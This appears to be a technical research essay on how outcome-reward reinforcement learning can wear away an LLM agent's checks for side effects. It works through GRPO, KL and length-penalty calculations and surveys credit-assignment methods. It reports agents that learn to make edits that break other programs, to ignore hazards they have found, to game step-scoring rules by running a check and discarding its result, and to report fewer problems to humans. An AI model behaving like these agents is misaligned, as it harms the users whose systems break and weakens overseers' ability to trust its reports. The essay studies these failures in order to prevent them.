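A check usually takes up steps that the agent could use for the task. Suppose that searching for other programs uses up the last available steps in one of every 40 runs that would otherwise have passed. The success rate then falls from 0.80 without the search to 0.78 with it. The expected change in θ is therefore small but always negative. At *p* = 0.5 and a step size of 1, it is 0.25 × (−0.02) = −0.005 per update.

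Repeating the calculation with the new value of *p* each time gives the following.

| Expected updates | *p*, starting from 0.50 | *p*, starting from 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 500 | 0.13 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| 2,000 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

A disadvantage of two percentage points is enough to nearly eliminate the search. Unlike neutral drift, this *active suppression* has a direction. The right-hand column shows that a strong habit declines slowly at first, because an agent that nearly always searches produces few runs without the search for comparison. A developer who tested this agent after 500 updates would see only a slight decline, but by 2,000 updates the habit would be almost gone.

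The number of updates depends on the step size, so 1,000 isn't a forecast for any real model. Halving the step size would about double the number. With a single group of eight per update, the random change in θ is at first more than ten times the expected change, so some agents would end up checking more by chance. If the same choice came up in 64 groups per update, the random change would be one-eighth as large, and after 1,000 updates the total expected change would clearly exceed it.

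Developers introduce such penalties in several ways, usually for good reasons. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes ThinkPrune, which gives zero reward to any response over a token limit and lowers that limit from one round of training to the next. Under such a limit, a check doesn't affect the reward in a short run, but it reduces the reward to zero if it pushes the run over the limit.

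Softer length penalties lower the reward in more runs. In *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, the penalty begins as a response approaches the maximum length. In *MAGE* (2026), which trains language agents on games and other tasks, the penalty rises steadily from 0 at half the maximum length to 1 at the maximum. A check that lengthens a response from 60% to 65% of the maximum adds 0.1 to this penalty. Success earns 10 points and failure loses 10, so the check lowers the average reward as much as a drop of half a percentage point in the success rate would.

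Whether a length penalty discourages checks depends on how it is calculated. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) penalizes successful runs for turns longer than 2,000 tokens and averages the penalty over all the turns in the run. A short search in its own turn would add no penalty and would even lower the average, while long reasoning within a single turn about what an edit might break could raise it. This rule therefore favours quick lookups over long reasoning, probably unintentionally.

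*Discounting* has a similar effect. A discount factor γ below 1 multiplies the reward by γ for each extra step before it arrives. With γ = 0.99 per action, a search that takes two extra actions reduces the value of a success by about 2%, so a success rate of 0.80 is worth about 0.784 after a search. But Yang and colleagues report that nearly all training programs for language models set γ to 1, so discounting is probably not a common cause of lost checks today.

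Small penalties can also have large effects, because many versions of GRPO divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose all eight runs pass and a length penalty gives the four runs with the search 0.99 and the others 1.00. The average is 0.995 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are −1 and +1, and θ falls by 0.5. In the second row of the earlier table, where two runs with the search failed the test, θ falls by only about 0.29 after the same division, so the 0.01 penalty lowers θ more than the two failures do.

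A group in which every run passes produces no update under a pure outcome reward, but once a length penalty is added, updates from such groups strongly discourage checks because checks make runs longer. This probably matters most late in training, when the agent passes nearly every time and runs differ mainly in length. In versions of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, such as the one Mishra and colleagues analyse, the effect stays proportional to the penalty.

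Searching for programs that read the file might also help the agent find the right setting. In that case, *S*_check is higher than *S*_skip, and training strengthens the search. The same happens if ignoring the hazard sometimes makes the task itself fail.

### When carelessness raises the score

In the previous case, the agent lost reward because checking took time. In other cases, the harmful action is a better route to the reward, as with the robot whose quickest path went through the vase. The same formula applies, but the gap between the success rates can be much larger.

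Suppose the agent searches and finds that the neighbouring program needs the old setting. A careful agent might then stop and ask the user, or try a harder change that leaves the setting alone. Both are reasonable, but the test often still fails. If the success rate after a search is 0.50 instead of 0.80, the probability of searching falls from *p* = 0.5 to 0.06 in fewer than 70 expected updates, compared with about 1,000 when the gap was 0.02. Making the search quicker wouldn't help much, because the agent loses reward for what it does with the information.

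Training also affects what the agent does after it finds the conflict. The agent can avoid breaking the neighbouring program, or it can make the edit anyway and pass as often as an agent that never searched. Assume that its success rate is 0.50 in the first case and 0.80 in the second. Each time the agent finds the conflict, training pushes it towards making the edit anyway. The more often it does so, the less reward it loses by searching, and the weaker the pressure against searching becomes.

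The result depends on how often the agent searches at the start. If it initially searches in half of its runs and spares the program in half of the cases where it finds a conflict, both rates fall together and reach 1% at the same time. If it instead starts by searching in 95% of runs, it still searches in about 93% of them when the rate of sparing the program has fallen from 50% to 1%, so it continues to look for conflicts but rarely acts on the ones it finds.

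The same reward can thus lead one model to overlook a hazard and another to notice it and ignore it. This calculation treats thinking about the program and sparing it as separate choices, but real networks may link them. For example, training against sparing the program might also weaken the tendency to think about it. Still, the calculation gives a reason to doubt that models naturally fail to notice hazards whenever carelessness earns more reward.

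### A penalty for departing from the starting model

Many training programs include a *KL penalty*, which works against all of these changes. The program uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. It multiplies this measure by a weight β and subtracts the result from the reward.

For the single choice, with θ₀ as the starting logit, the expected gradient becomes

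*p*(1 − *p*) [ (*S*_check − *S*_skip) − β(θ − θ₀) ]

The new penalty term pulls θ back toward θ₀, and the pull grows stronger the further θ moves. It balances the reward when θ = θ₀ + (*S*_check − *S*_skip)/β. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's equations contain a term of the same form. When *p* starts at 0.5, the balance points are as follows.

| Case | *S*_check − *S*_skip | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 | β = 0.001 |
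|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral check | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Check with a small cost | −0.02 | 0.45 | 0.27 | almost 0 |
| Carelessness raises the score | −0.30 | 0.05 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

If checking doesn't affect the reward, even a weak penalty eventually returns the agent to its original rate of checking. If checking lowers the reward, the penalty preserves the habit only when β is about as large as the loss or larger. With β = 0.02 and a loss of 0.02, the agent goes from checking in half of its runs to checking in about a quarter. With β = 0.001, the penalty has practically no effect on how often the agent ends up checking.

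*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), which studies why models trained on human preferences agree too readily with users, analyses the same kind of penalized training. There too, the change in a behaviour grows with the reward gap and with *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is how often the starting model shows the behaviour. Behaviours that it shows almost always or almost never therefore change least, like the checking that the agent did in 95% of runs before training.

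Developers can't just make β large, because the KL penalty applies to everything the model learns. D'Aliberti and colleagues trained a small model with several values of β. With larger values, the model kept more of its variety of correct solutions but solved fewer problems. They also tested a method that stores one example of each correct solution and keeps training on all of them equally. At the same level of variety, this method gave more correct answers on average across three kinds of problem, although the KL penalty did better on two of the three. Some researchers omit the penalty, as Lochab and colleagues did in their experiments to isolate the effect of the reward.

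A KL penalty also preserves the starting model's bad habits as much as its good ones. If the starting model searches for other programs in only 2% of runs and searching does not affect the score, the penalty keeps the rate near 2%.

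## Hazards that rarely affect the score, and finer credit assignment

Step 2 of the argument, that the hazard does not change the score, is only nearly true for many hazards. An agent may delete a shared file that it needs itself ten steps later, or break a program that the test relies on. The run then fails, and training discourages the carelessness.

### A hazard that spoils one run in a hundred

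Suppose an agent that skips the search in the configuration example breaks the neighbouring program in 20% of its runs, and the failing test needs that program in 5% of those cases. The test then can't pass in 1% of all runs. If an agent that searches first passes 80% of the time, one that skips the search passes 0.80 × 0.99 = 79.2% of the time.

In the update formula, *S*_check − *S*_skip is now 0.008 instead of 0, so the average update favours searching. But the reward reflects very little of the damage. In 1,000 careless runs, the agent breaks the neighbouring program 200 times but loses only 8 passes.

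The difference is also hard to tell from luck. If *n* runs include the search and *n* runs skip it, the standard error of the difference between their pass rates is

√(0.800 × 0.200/*n* + 0.792 × 0.208/*n*) = √(0.3247/*n*)

A common threshold for a real difference is two standard errors. A difference of 0.008 reaches it only if the standard error is at most 0.004, which requires *n* = 0.3247/0.004² ≈ 20,300 runs of each kind.

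Every training update includes the small push toward searching, even if the push is too small to detect. But the push accumulates in proportion to the number of runs, while the random changes accumulate in proportion to the square root of that number. If the agent searches about half the time, the accumulated push reaches twice the typical random change only after about 40,000 runs. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on AppWorld for 50 updates, with 25 tasks per update and 8 runs per task, or 10,000 runs in total. Even if every task contained the hazard, the push would only about equal the typical random change, and roughly one such agent in six would end up searching less than at the start.

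An agent that rarely searches learns even more slowly. With a step size of 1 and no noise, 1,000 expected updates would take an agent from searching in 50% of runs to 83%. An agent that started at 5% would reach only 8%.

These numbers describe the search as an isolated choice. A language model uses the same parameters for many choices, so if looking before editing helps slightly on thousands of different tasks, the small updates could add up to a general habit. Small disadvantages can add up in the same way. If searching sometimes uses up steps the agent needed, and this lowers its pass rate by one percentage point, from 0.800 to 0.790, training would favor skipping the search, which has a pass rate of 0.792.

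| Case | Pass rate with the search | Pass rate without | Runs of each kind to tell them apart | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare hazard, search costs nothing | 0.800 | 0.792 | 20,300 | Towards searching |
| Rare hazard, search costs one point | 0.790 | 0.792 | 331,000 | Against searching |
| Rare hazard, agent usually fails the task | 0.200 | 0.198 | 319,000 | Towards searching |
| Rare hazard, agent nearly always passes | 0.980 | 0.970 | 2,000 | Towards searching |
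| Hazard never affects the test | 0.800 | 0.800 | No number is enough | None |

When the search lowers the score by one point, training discourages it so weakly that random drift would probably matter more in a modest training programme.

### Noise from the rest of the run

Rare hazards are harder to learn about in long runs because the agent can fail in many other ways. If unrelated failures hold its pass rate to 20%, a hazard that ruins 1% of runs lowers that rate by only 0.2 percentage points. At an 80% pass rate, the same hazard would lower it by 0.8 points. The noise is almost the same in both cases, so detecting the hazard's effect at the 20% pass rate takes about 16 times as many runs.

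Giving every step the final reward also reinforces redundant actions in successful runs and suppresses useful ones in failed runs, as *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) notes. These errors largely cancel out over enough runs, but until then they hide the effect of any single check.

Many runs also contribute nothing to training. In *Learning from Viable Failure Prefixes*, Zhou and Li (2026) trained agents on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Early in training, most attempts failed, and over 90% of steps got zero credit under GRPO because every run in their group had the same result.

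### Harm that comes after the reward

In Ma and colleagues' set-up, an attempt ends when the model declares the task complete or reaches a turn limit, and the environment then assigns the outcome reward. Suppose the neighbouring program next runs at midnight and crashes. Even if the crash is certain and serious, it comes after the reward, so *S*_check and *S*_skip are equal and more runs won't reveal a difference.

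Researchers usually use *delayed rewards* to mean rewards that arrive late in a run. An agent can learn from those, if slowly, but it can't learn from harm that occurs after its run has ended unless somebody includes that harm in the score. For example, the grader could start the neighbouring program before scoring. A developer could also have the agent do several tasks in a row on the same files and give the reward at the end, much as *BOBA* tested models on long chains of requests. The careless edit would then lower the agent's reward, but the failure it caused might come many turns later.

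### Dividing the outcome among the steps

Better credit assignment is an obvious remedy for the noise. Most methods start from the *value* of a situation, *V*(*s*), which is the reward the current agent can expect from there. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, this is the chance of passing. The credit for a step is the change in value that it brings:

credit for step *t* = *V*(*s*ₜ₊₁) − *V*(*s*ₜ)

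In a successful run of the configuration task, the values might look like this.

| Step | Chance of passing afterwards | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the run | 0.80 | |
| Find the wrong setting | 0.95 | +0.15 |
| Search for other programs | 0.95 | 0 |
| Change the setting | 0.98 | +0.03 |
| Finish, and the test passes | 1.00 | +0.02 |

The credits add up to 0.20, the final reward minus the value at the start. If the group's average reward was 0.80, GRPO without division by the standard deviation would give each of the four steps the full 0.20. Nobody knows the true values, so researchers have tried several ways to estimate them.

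**A learned critic.** *Proximal policy optimization* (PPO), an older method than GRPO, trains a second network to predict the final reward from an unfinished run. Each step is credited according to how it changes this prediction. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) tested such critics on maths problems, comparing their predictions with the average result of 256 continuations from each intermediate step. The critics looked well trained by the usual measure of fit, but even late in training only about 65% of one critic's predictions were within 0.05 of the reference average. Given five possible next steps sampled from the same point, the critic picked the best one little more often than chance for most of training.

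Kazemnejad and colleagues' method, VinePPO, replaces PPO's critic with direct sampling. The model continues from each step several times, nine by default, and the average reward is used as the step's value. For a model with 7 billion parameters, each update took up to twice as long, but the model matched PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time. They also found that most reasoning steps hardly change the chance of solving the problem, so steps that barely affect the score are common even without side effects.

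Returning to an intermediate step in a maths problem is simple because it only requires giving the model the text up to that step. For an agent that edits files, it would also require restoring the files and the state of every running program.

**Grouping by shared situations.** *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) avoids the extra continuations. Its method, GiGPO, runs the agent several times on the same task and finds situations that recur, such as the same page of search results in a web shop. It compares the rewards that followed the agent's actions in each of these situations and adds the result to the ordinary credit for the whole run. In the configuration example, every run that has found the wrong setting but not yet edited the file could form one group.

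This comparison removes the variation due to luck in earlier steps. Suppose the agent passes 98% of the time once it has found the wrong setting and searched. Detecting a hazard that ruins 1% of runs then takes about 2,000 comparisons of each kind, instead of 20,300. But the comparison gives no credit if every run in a group earns the same reward. Zhou and Li found that this happened at about 65% of GiGPO's steps early in WebShop training.

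The result also depends on which situations are treated as the same. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) warns that decisions in one group may follow different amounts of progress. When Ma and colleagues applied GiGPO to AppWorld, they grouped situations by which of the task's tests currently passed and ignored the contents of the database. A run in which the agent had already sent a duplicate payment request could therefore be grouped with one in which it had not.

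Ma and colleagues' method, ProCredit, runs the task's tests after every turn. It gives the turn a bonus of half any increase in the fraction of tests that pass, or a penalty of half any decrease. In their example, an agent must move a wake-up alarm to 06:00 and switch off two others. Each change makes one more test pass and earns a bonus of 0.167. The credit for a turn is the final reward plus all bonuses, minus all penalties, from that turn on, so reading the list of alarms first gets as much credit as the change that follows it.

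With ProCredit, a 4-billion-parameter model completed 71.5% of AppWorld's ordinary test tasks, compared with 66.3% under GRPO. A 35-billion-parameter model did about as well with ProCredit (78.7%) as with the best method that used only outcomes (78.5%).

ProCredit measures progress only with tests that fail at the start. A test that checks whether existing records are unchanged passes before the agent acts, so it doesn't count as progress, although it still counts towards the final reward. If the agent changes an unrelated record and such a test catches it, every turn loses the final reward equally, with no extra penalty for the turn that did the damage. Including these tests in the progress measure would fix this, but only for damage that a test covers.

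### Finer credit can make checks more expensive

GiGPO usually discounts rewards by a factor of 0.95 per step, so when every run in a group passes, it gives more credit to editing the file immediately than to searching first.

Ma and colleagues call this a "length tax". They prove that adding a turn that changes nothing lowers the credit of earlier turns by 5% of the discounted reward still to come, whatever the turn was for. At a pass rate of 80%, that is about four percentage points, or five times the credit the search gains by avoiding the rare hazard.

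They also found that, in training, the 9-billion-parameter model's runs were 20% shorter with ProCredit's discount than under GRPO. Among groups in which every run passed, the shortest run had the highest average credit in 92% to 94%, depending on the model's size. When they recalculated the credit for the same runs without the discount, the figure was only 5% to 16%. The 9-billion-parameter model also solved fewer hard tasks with the discount, 9.8% instead of 19.4%, so some of the steps it dropped were probably useful. They did not record whether the dropped steps included safety checks.

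### Exact credit for a score-neutral side effect

If a training program computed every value exactly, an action that didn't affect the score would get zero credit, because the value would be the same before and after it. Deleting an unrelated file that no test covers is one such action. In the configuration example, the damage comes from a useful edit. Changing the setting raises the chance of passing from 0.95 to 0.98 whether or not it breaks the neighbouring program, so the careless edit gets the same +0.03 credit as a harmless one.

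A critic that reads the whole run may well detect the broken program. But it is trained to predict the final reward, and the breakage doesn't help with that. Continuing from the broken state a million times wouldn't help either, because those runs pass as often as runs from an intact state. Balogh's result about harm labels also applies, since none of these methods uses information about harm beyond what affects the reward. Kazemnejad and colleagues say that VinePPO optimizes a given reward and does not design a new one.

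Exact credit would still remove the random drift described earlier, because an unrelated failure could no longer make a harmless search less likely. An agent that began with a habit of checking would also be less likely to lose it by chance.

Exact credit assignment would also speed up learning about hazards that occasionally spoil the task. In 400 runs without the search, the careless edit ruins the test about four times. An exact method would attribute those four failures to the edit and ignore failures with other causes. The standard error of a count of rare events is roughly its square root, so four failures are about two standard errors from zero. About 400 careless runs would therefore be enough, instead of 20,300 runs of each kind.

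Current credit-assignment methods are imprecise. At a true pass rate of 0.8, an average over nine continuations has a typical error of 0.13, much larger than the 0.008 change in pass rate from skipping the search. According to *AgentOPSD* (2026), learned critics, step-scoring models and extra continuations also bring back the overhead that GRPO was meant to avoid.

### The theory of learning from outcomes alone

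It may seem that an agent that sees only final scores must need far more experience than one that gets a score at every step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that this is often wrong. They consider learning from a fixed collection of runs, each labelled only with its total reward. From these totals, a learner can estimate the reward of each step and then use any method designed for step rewards. For a given agent, the error in its estimated average reward is at most proportional to

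*H*^(3/2) × √(*C* × log(|*R*|/δ) / *n*)

Here *H* is the number of steps in a run, *n* the number of runs, |*R*| the number of reward functions the learner considers, and δ the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. *C* measures coverage. If the agent takes some action in some situation ten times as often as that happens in the collected runs, *C* is at least 10.

Surprisingly, only single actions need coverage, not whole runs, of which there are exponentially many. Errors about early and late steps could cancel out in the total, but many runs pass through the same situation and then continue differently, so such errors would show up as unexplained variation in the totals. The guarantee is still loose for long runs. The number of runs needed for a fixed error grows with *H*³, so going from 10 steps to 64 multiplies it by about 260.

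*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that collect their own experience. With good coverage, its algorithm comes within *ε* of the best possible average reward after a number of runs that grows with *H*³/*ε*². Apart from a factor of about *H*, this matches a comparable algorithm that sees every step's reward. To benefit from avoiding the rare hazard, an agent must get within 0.008 of the best reward, which makes the 1/*ε*² factor about 15,600. The 20,300 runs in the earlier calculation come from the same square-root law.

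They also prove that learning from outcomes alone can take exponentially more runs. Their example is a family of two-step problems in which the reward depends on *d* unknown numbers. With a reward at each step, a learner needs roughly *d*²/*ε*² runs to get within *ε* of the best result. With only the total reward, it needs at least e^(*cd*) runs, for some constant *c*, even to get within 0.1 of the best result three times out of four. Doubling *d* multiplies the first number by four but squares the second. The proof shows that the problem is as hard as one in which nearly every attempt earns the same reward, so the learner can't tell from most attempts where to look next.

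These theorems are about whether good algorithms exist, and language-model training uses other algorithms. Chen and colleagues say that their main algorithm requires a computationally inefficient optimization. More importantly, both papers define the outcome reward as the sum of the step rewards. If damage to the neighbouring program doesn't change the outcome reward, it doesn't change that sum either. The theorems therefore apply to hazards that sometimes spoil the task, but they don't make it easier to learn about damage that never affects the score.

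### Judging each step

A *process reward model* scores each step, so it can add information that the outcome lacks, depending on how it was trained. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes work by Lightman and colleagues in which people marked each step of a maths solution as correct or not, and a model learned to predict their judgments. Checking solutions with this model improved maths performance by about 8% compared with using a model trained only on final answers.

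Human labels are expensive, so some researchers derive step scores from outcomes. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a model on final answers to estimate how likely an unfinished solution is to end correctly, and labels each step by how much it changes that estimate. This is also a way of assigning credit based on outcomes, so it too leaves side effects unpenalized when they don't affect the final answer.

Jia and colleagues prove an exact version of this. They take any reference agent and score each step by its advantage, meaning how much better or worse the step is than the reference agent's average choice. Another agent's expected total over a whole run then equals its average outcome reward minus the reference agent's. Two agents with the same pass rate therefore have the same expected total, even if one of them breaks the neighbouring program in every run.

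A process reward model adds information about damage only if its labels come from someone or something that can detect the damage. A person who judges only whether an edit helps to pass the test will approve the hasty edit, and judging whether it could break something else requires knowing which programs read the file. Language models may not yet be good enough to supply these labels. In the AgentHorizon tests, even the best model judge correctly labelled only 24.1% of the runs with side effects, although it rejected many more.

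Scoring steps lets a developer reward the search itself, even in runs where nothing would have gone wrong, instead of waiting for a rare failure. But *PBSD* (2026) warns that when a rule for scoring steps captures only part of what matters, agents may learn to satisfy the rule. For example, an agent that earns a bonus for searching can run the search, ignore the result, and make the same edit.

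## From unrewarded checks to missing attention

Step 4 of the argument is that an agent won't notice a hazard if training never rewarded it for noticing. But an agent can notice a hazard in several ways. In the configuration example, it might search for other programs that read the file, or write "other programs may need this setting" in its reasoning. Part of the network might also respond to the fact that other programs use the file, even if nothing the agent writes or does shows it. Training affects commands, written reasoning and hidden responses differently, so an agent can lose one and keep another.

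### Commands, written reasoning and hidden responses

A language model samples its reasoning token by token, just as it samples a command, and the update rule treats both alike. When Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) train agents on AppWorld with CANOPY in *Explore More, Drift Less*, they count the agent's thinking and code together as "action tokens". Their training program skips the text that the environment returns, such as error messages, and applies the run's advantage to everything else.

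So if a run has an advantage of +0.25, the sentence about other programs, the search and the edit each get +0.25. The earlier results about searching, including the effect of a length penalty, therefore apply to the sentence too.

Training an agent to write the right thing doesn't guarantee that it will act on it. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters had to write a line stating its belief before each action. Rewarding that line alone did not teach the agent when to keep gathering information and when to answer. Adding a belief reward to the reward for actions left accuracy about the same on one benchmark (35.9% against 35.3%) and lowered it on two others, in one case from 55.5% to 45.8%. In another set-up, where a language model scored the belief at every turn and the agent also received the outcome reward, belief rewards raised accuracy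 in eight of nine settings. An agent could therefore learn to write accurate sentences about neighbouring programs without becoming more careful with their files.

Hidden responses are harder to reason about. *Activations* are the numbers that a network computes to produce each token. The agent doesn't sample them, so they have no probability for the update rule to raise or lower. Training can change them only by changing parameters that also affect the probabilities of tokens.

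A tiny network is enough to show what follows. Let *u* be how strongly a hidden unit responds when other programs use the file, *w* how strongly that response pushes the agent towards searching, and *c* the agent's general inclination to search. The logit of searching is then

θ = *w* × *u* + *c*

By the chain rule, the expected gradient is *g* for *c*, *g* × *u* for *w*, and *g* × *w* for *u*, where *g* is the expected gradient from before, *p*(1 − *p*)(*S*_check − *S*_skip). If searching does not affect the score, *g* is zero and training changes none of the three on average. If *w* is zero, the response has no influence on the output, so training does not change *u*, whatever the reward.

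Suppose searching slightly reduces the reward, so that *g* is negative, and start from *u* = 3, *w* = 1 and *c* = −3. The logit is 0, so the agent searches half the time. At first *w* falls three times as fast as *u*. With small steps, *u*² − *w*² stays constant at 8, because both squares change at the same rate, 2*guw*. When *w* reaches zero, *u* is therefore still √8, about 2.83, while *c* has fallen to about −3.35, and the agent searches in only 3% of runs. The hidden unit has kept 94% of its strength but no longer affects what the agent does.

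If the starting values of *u* and *w* were swapped, the response would disappear and the link would survive, so this calculation doesn't predict that models always keep their hidden responses. But a language model may also use the response for other purposes, such as explaining what a shared file is for, and any training on those uses would help preserve it. The agents in *Avalon-M1*, which still recognised problems while reporting fewer of them to humans, may have lost a link of this kind.

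It's debatable whether an agent in this state notices the hazard. Someone reading its commands and reasoning would find no sign that it does, and the neighbouring program breaks either way. But to fix the problem, a developer would only have to reconnect the response to the agent's actions, which is probably easier than teaching the agent what a shared file is.

### Why unrewarded knowledge can survive

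Unlike Balogh's network, a language model starts reinforcement learning with the information that changing a shared setting can break other programs. An average update of zero leaves that information unchanged.

A network's parameters don't decay between updates, so its unused knowledge doesn't fade with time as a person's does. Some training programs shrink every parameter slightly at each update, a technique known as weight decay. But with a typical decay setting of 0.01 and the learning rate that Pu and colleagues used, 90 updates would shrink a parameter by less than three parts in a million. If the agent stops thinking about hazards, something other than this decay must have removed the habit.

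Training can discourage checks because they use up steps, as the earlier calculations showed. Another possible cause is *interference*, in which updates for one kind of task change behaviour on another because both depend on the same parameters. Suppose one training task in ten has a hazard that can spoil the task itself. Searching for hazards first raises the pass rate on those tasks by five percentage points, but it wastes steps on the other nine and lowers their pass rate by one point. The average effect is 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.4 points, so an agent that can't tell the tasks apart will gradually stop searching, even where it would help. If it can tell them apart, it will learn to search only where there is a hazard. Interference is therefore most dangerous for hazards that the model doesn't yet recognise reliably.

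Narrow training tasks can also reduce the range of things an agent does. Pu and colleagues had only 90 training tasks, so they ran every task 32 times in each of 90 updates, for a total of 2,880 attempts per task. They tracked the model's *entropy*, which is high when the model spreads its choices over many possible next tokens and close to zero when it nearly always picks the same one. Then they repeated the training, changing one feature at a time.

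| Version of the training | Final entropy | Final training reward | Ordinary test tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.217 | 0.997 | 79.5% |
| Each run's loss averaged separately | 0.140 | 0.994 | 74.1% |
| Hardest tasks removed | 0.093 | 0.993 | 73.5% |
| No KL penalty | 0.038 | 0.984 | 72.5% |

The training reward is almost the same in every row, so a developer who watched only the reward would have missed the narrowing. The versions with and without the KL penalty learned almost identically for the first half of training. The entropy of the version without the penalty collapsed only after about 70 updates. That version also became numerically unstable, which may explain part of its lower score. Pu and colleagues trained each version only once.

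The second row comes from how the loss is averaged. If the training program first averages the loss over each run's tokens, a token in a long run counts for less than one in a short run. Pu and colleagues argue that this steers the model towards the short runs it already produces. Careful runs tend to be longer, so their tokens would count for less. But the averaging weakens the penalty for a careful run that fails as much as the reward for one that passes, so it shouldn't by itself suppress a neutral check.

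These results show that outcome training on a small set of tasks can make a model's behaviour much narrower, but not whether checks are among the behaviours that disappear. Low entropy doesn't imply that the model has lost knowledge, since an agent that searches before every edit also has low entropy.

An agent can also retain relevant knowledge but act before considering it. Suppose an agent is about to edit a file, and each passage of reasoning it writes gives it a 20% chance of thinking of other programs that read the file. If it writes five passages before the edit, the chance that it thinks of them in time is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If training teaches it to edit after one passage, the chance falls to 20%. Its knowledge of shared files hasn't changed, and it would probably check if someone asked whether anything else reads the file.

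This is inattention in the sense used earlier, and it seems the most plausible way for step 4 to be true of a language model. It requires some pressure to act sooner, from a length penalty, a turn limit or a discount on later rewards. Runs got shorter during Pu and colleagues' training, but they don't report whether the missing steps included checks for side effects.

### Reward can rise while information-gathering stalls

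Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, give the most direct evidence that training on outcome rewards can leave an agent with little tendency to seek information. They trained small language models on tasks where the agent has to ask for information it lacks. In one, the agent questions a simulated patient and then chooses a diagnosis from a list. In another, it works out a user's tastes by offering pairs of items to compare.

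Asking and learning were measured separately. In the medical task, each question was scored by the number of new clinical facts it drew from the patient. Learning was measured by how much the agent's confidence in the correct diagnosis rose relative to its confidence in the best wrong one. In the comparison task, a question counted as informative if neither item was better on every attribute the agent had asked about, and the agent counted as learning if its estimate moved closer to the user's real tastes.

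The reward rose during training, but the agents got only slightly better at using answers, and their questions did not become more informative and often became less so. Zou and colleagues call this *information self-locking*.

To see how much the agent relied on the patient, they replaced all of the patient's answers with "Unknown". This lowered the agent's score from 41.25 to 30.50 before training, but only from 61.00 to 55.50 after it. Training raised the score by 25 points without the answers and by just under 20 with them, so it had evidently made the agent better at guessing from the opening description. A measure of how consistently the agent stuck to its first judgment also rose from 78.7 to 92.8.

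Training can fail to improve questions that help the agent get the diagnosis right, because *S*_check in the update formula is the agent's own pass rate after it asks. Suppose a good question would raise the pass rate by 30 points if the agent always used the answer properly. If the agent does so only one time in ten, the pass rate rises by 3 points. Telling a 3-point difference from luck takes about 100 times as many runs as telling a 30-point difference from luck. Zou and colleagues tested this explanation by keeping the agent's questions fixed and using a hand-written rule or a stronger model to interpret the answers better. The quality of the questions then correlated much more strongly with the reward.

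Asking poor questions also limits how well an agent learns to use answers, because it gets few useful ones to practise on. Zou and colleagues prove, under several technical assumptions, that when an agent is weak at both asking questions and using answers, each update can improve these abilities at most in proportion to their current levels. The agent can therefore stay weak at both for a long time.

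A check can have no effect on the score because the hazard doesn't affect the task, but it can also have almost no effect because the agent ignores what it finds. An agent that searches for other programs, lists six and then edits the file anyway gains nothing from the search, even if one of the six is needed to pass the test.

To remedy this, Zou and colleagues propose marking each question as informative or not, and shifting credit within a run from uninformative questions to informative ones. A second version also shifts credit towards the steps where the agent's confidence moved in the right direction. These are the scores for one of their models, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct.

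| Task | Before training | Outcome reward only | With credit for informative questions | With credit for using the answers too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes, two attributes per question | 15.00 | 24.00 | 46.00 | 49.33 |
| Tastes, three attributes per question | 10.00 | 18.33 | 32.00 | 80.33 |
| Medical diagnosis | 39.00 | 50.50 | 57.25 | 61.25 |
| Troubleshooting, hard version | 13.33 | 21.33 | 36.00 | 42.33 |

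The large gains suggest that the models could have learned to ask questions and use the answers, but that the outcome reward alone was too weak a signal to teach them. The remedy requires considerable extra information. Someone has to decide what counts as informative, and in the second version the training program also needs access to the right answer.

Zou and colleagues saw a related pattern in τ²-Bench, where an agent helps a simulated customer fix a phone problem and both can take actions. Under ordinary outcome training, the agent settled on the route to reward that was easiest to find first, increasingly telling the customer what to do and using its own tools less. This solved some tasks, but those that needed the agent's own tools remained hard. After 70 updates, the average reward was 0.20, compared with 0.50 when the training program gave extra credit for useful tool calls and less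 for failed or repeated ones.

The models in these experiments are small and date from 2024, and stronger models may use answers well enough to avoid the problem. But every question in these tasks could have helped the agent earn reward. If outcome training can fail to strengthen such questions, it is even less likely to strengthen a check that helps only someone else.

### Checks that became more common

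Training on AppWorld has produced the opposite result. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (2025) introduced LOOP, which trains an agent using only a score from the tests at the end of each run. During training, the agent's documentation lookups rose from 3.0 to 4.7 per run. The average count of "assuming" words in its output fell from 0.68 to 0.024, and the average count of "dummy", a sign of made-up placeholder values, fell from 0.18 to 0.029.

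The agent read documentation more often and made fewer assumptions, even though neither behavior was directly rewarded. This happened because an agent in AppWorld that guesses how a program call works often guesses wrong and fails the task. In the update formula, this is the case where *S*_check is higher than *S*_skip.

Word counts can be misleading, since an agent might stop writing "assuming" but keep making assumptions. That is less likely here because the agent also looked up documentation more often, which it can't fake by changing its wording, and used fewer placeholder values.

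Outcome training made one agent seek more information and others seek less. The difference probably depends on how easily the agent can turn information into reward. The documentation for a program call gives the agent the exact names it needs next, and a wrong guess usually produces an error at once. A patient's answer helps only if the agent weighs it correctly against several possible diagnoses, which Zou and colleagues' models did badly. LOOP's model was also larger, with 32 billion parameters instead of 7 or 8 billion. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so this explanation is a guess.

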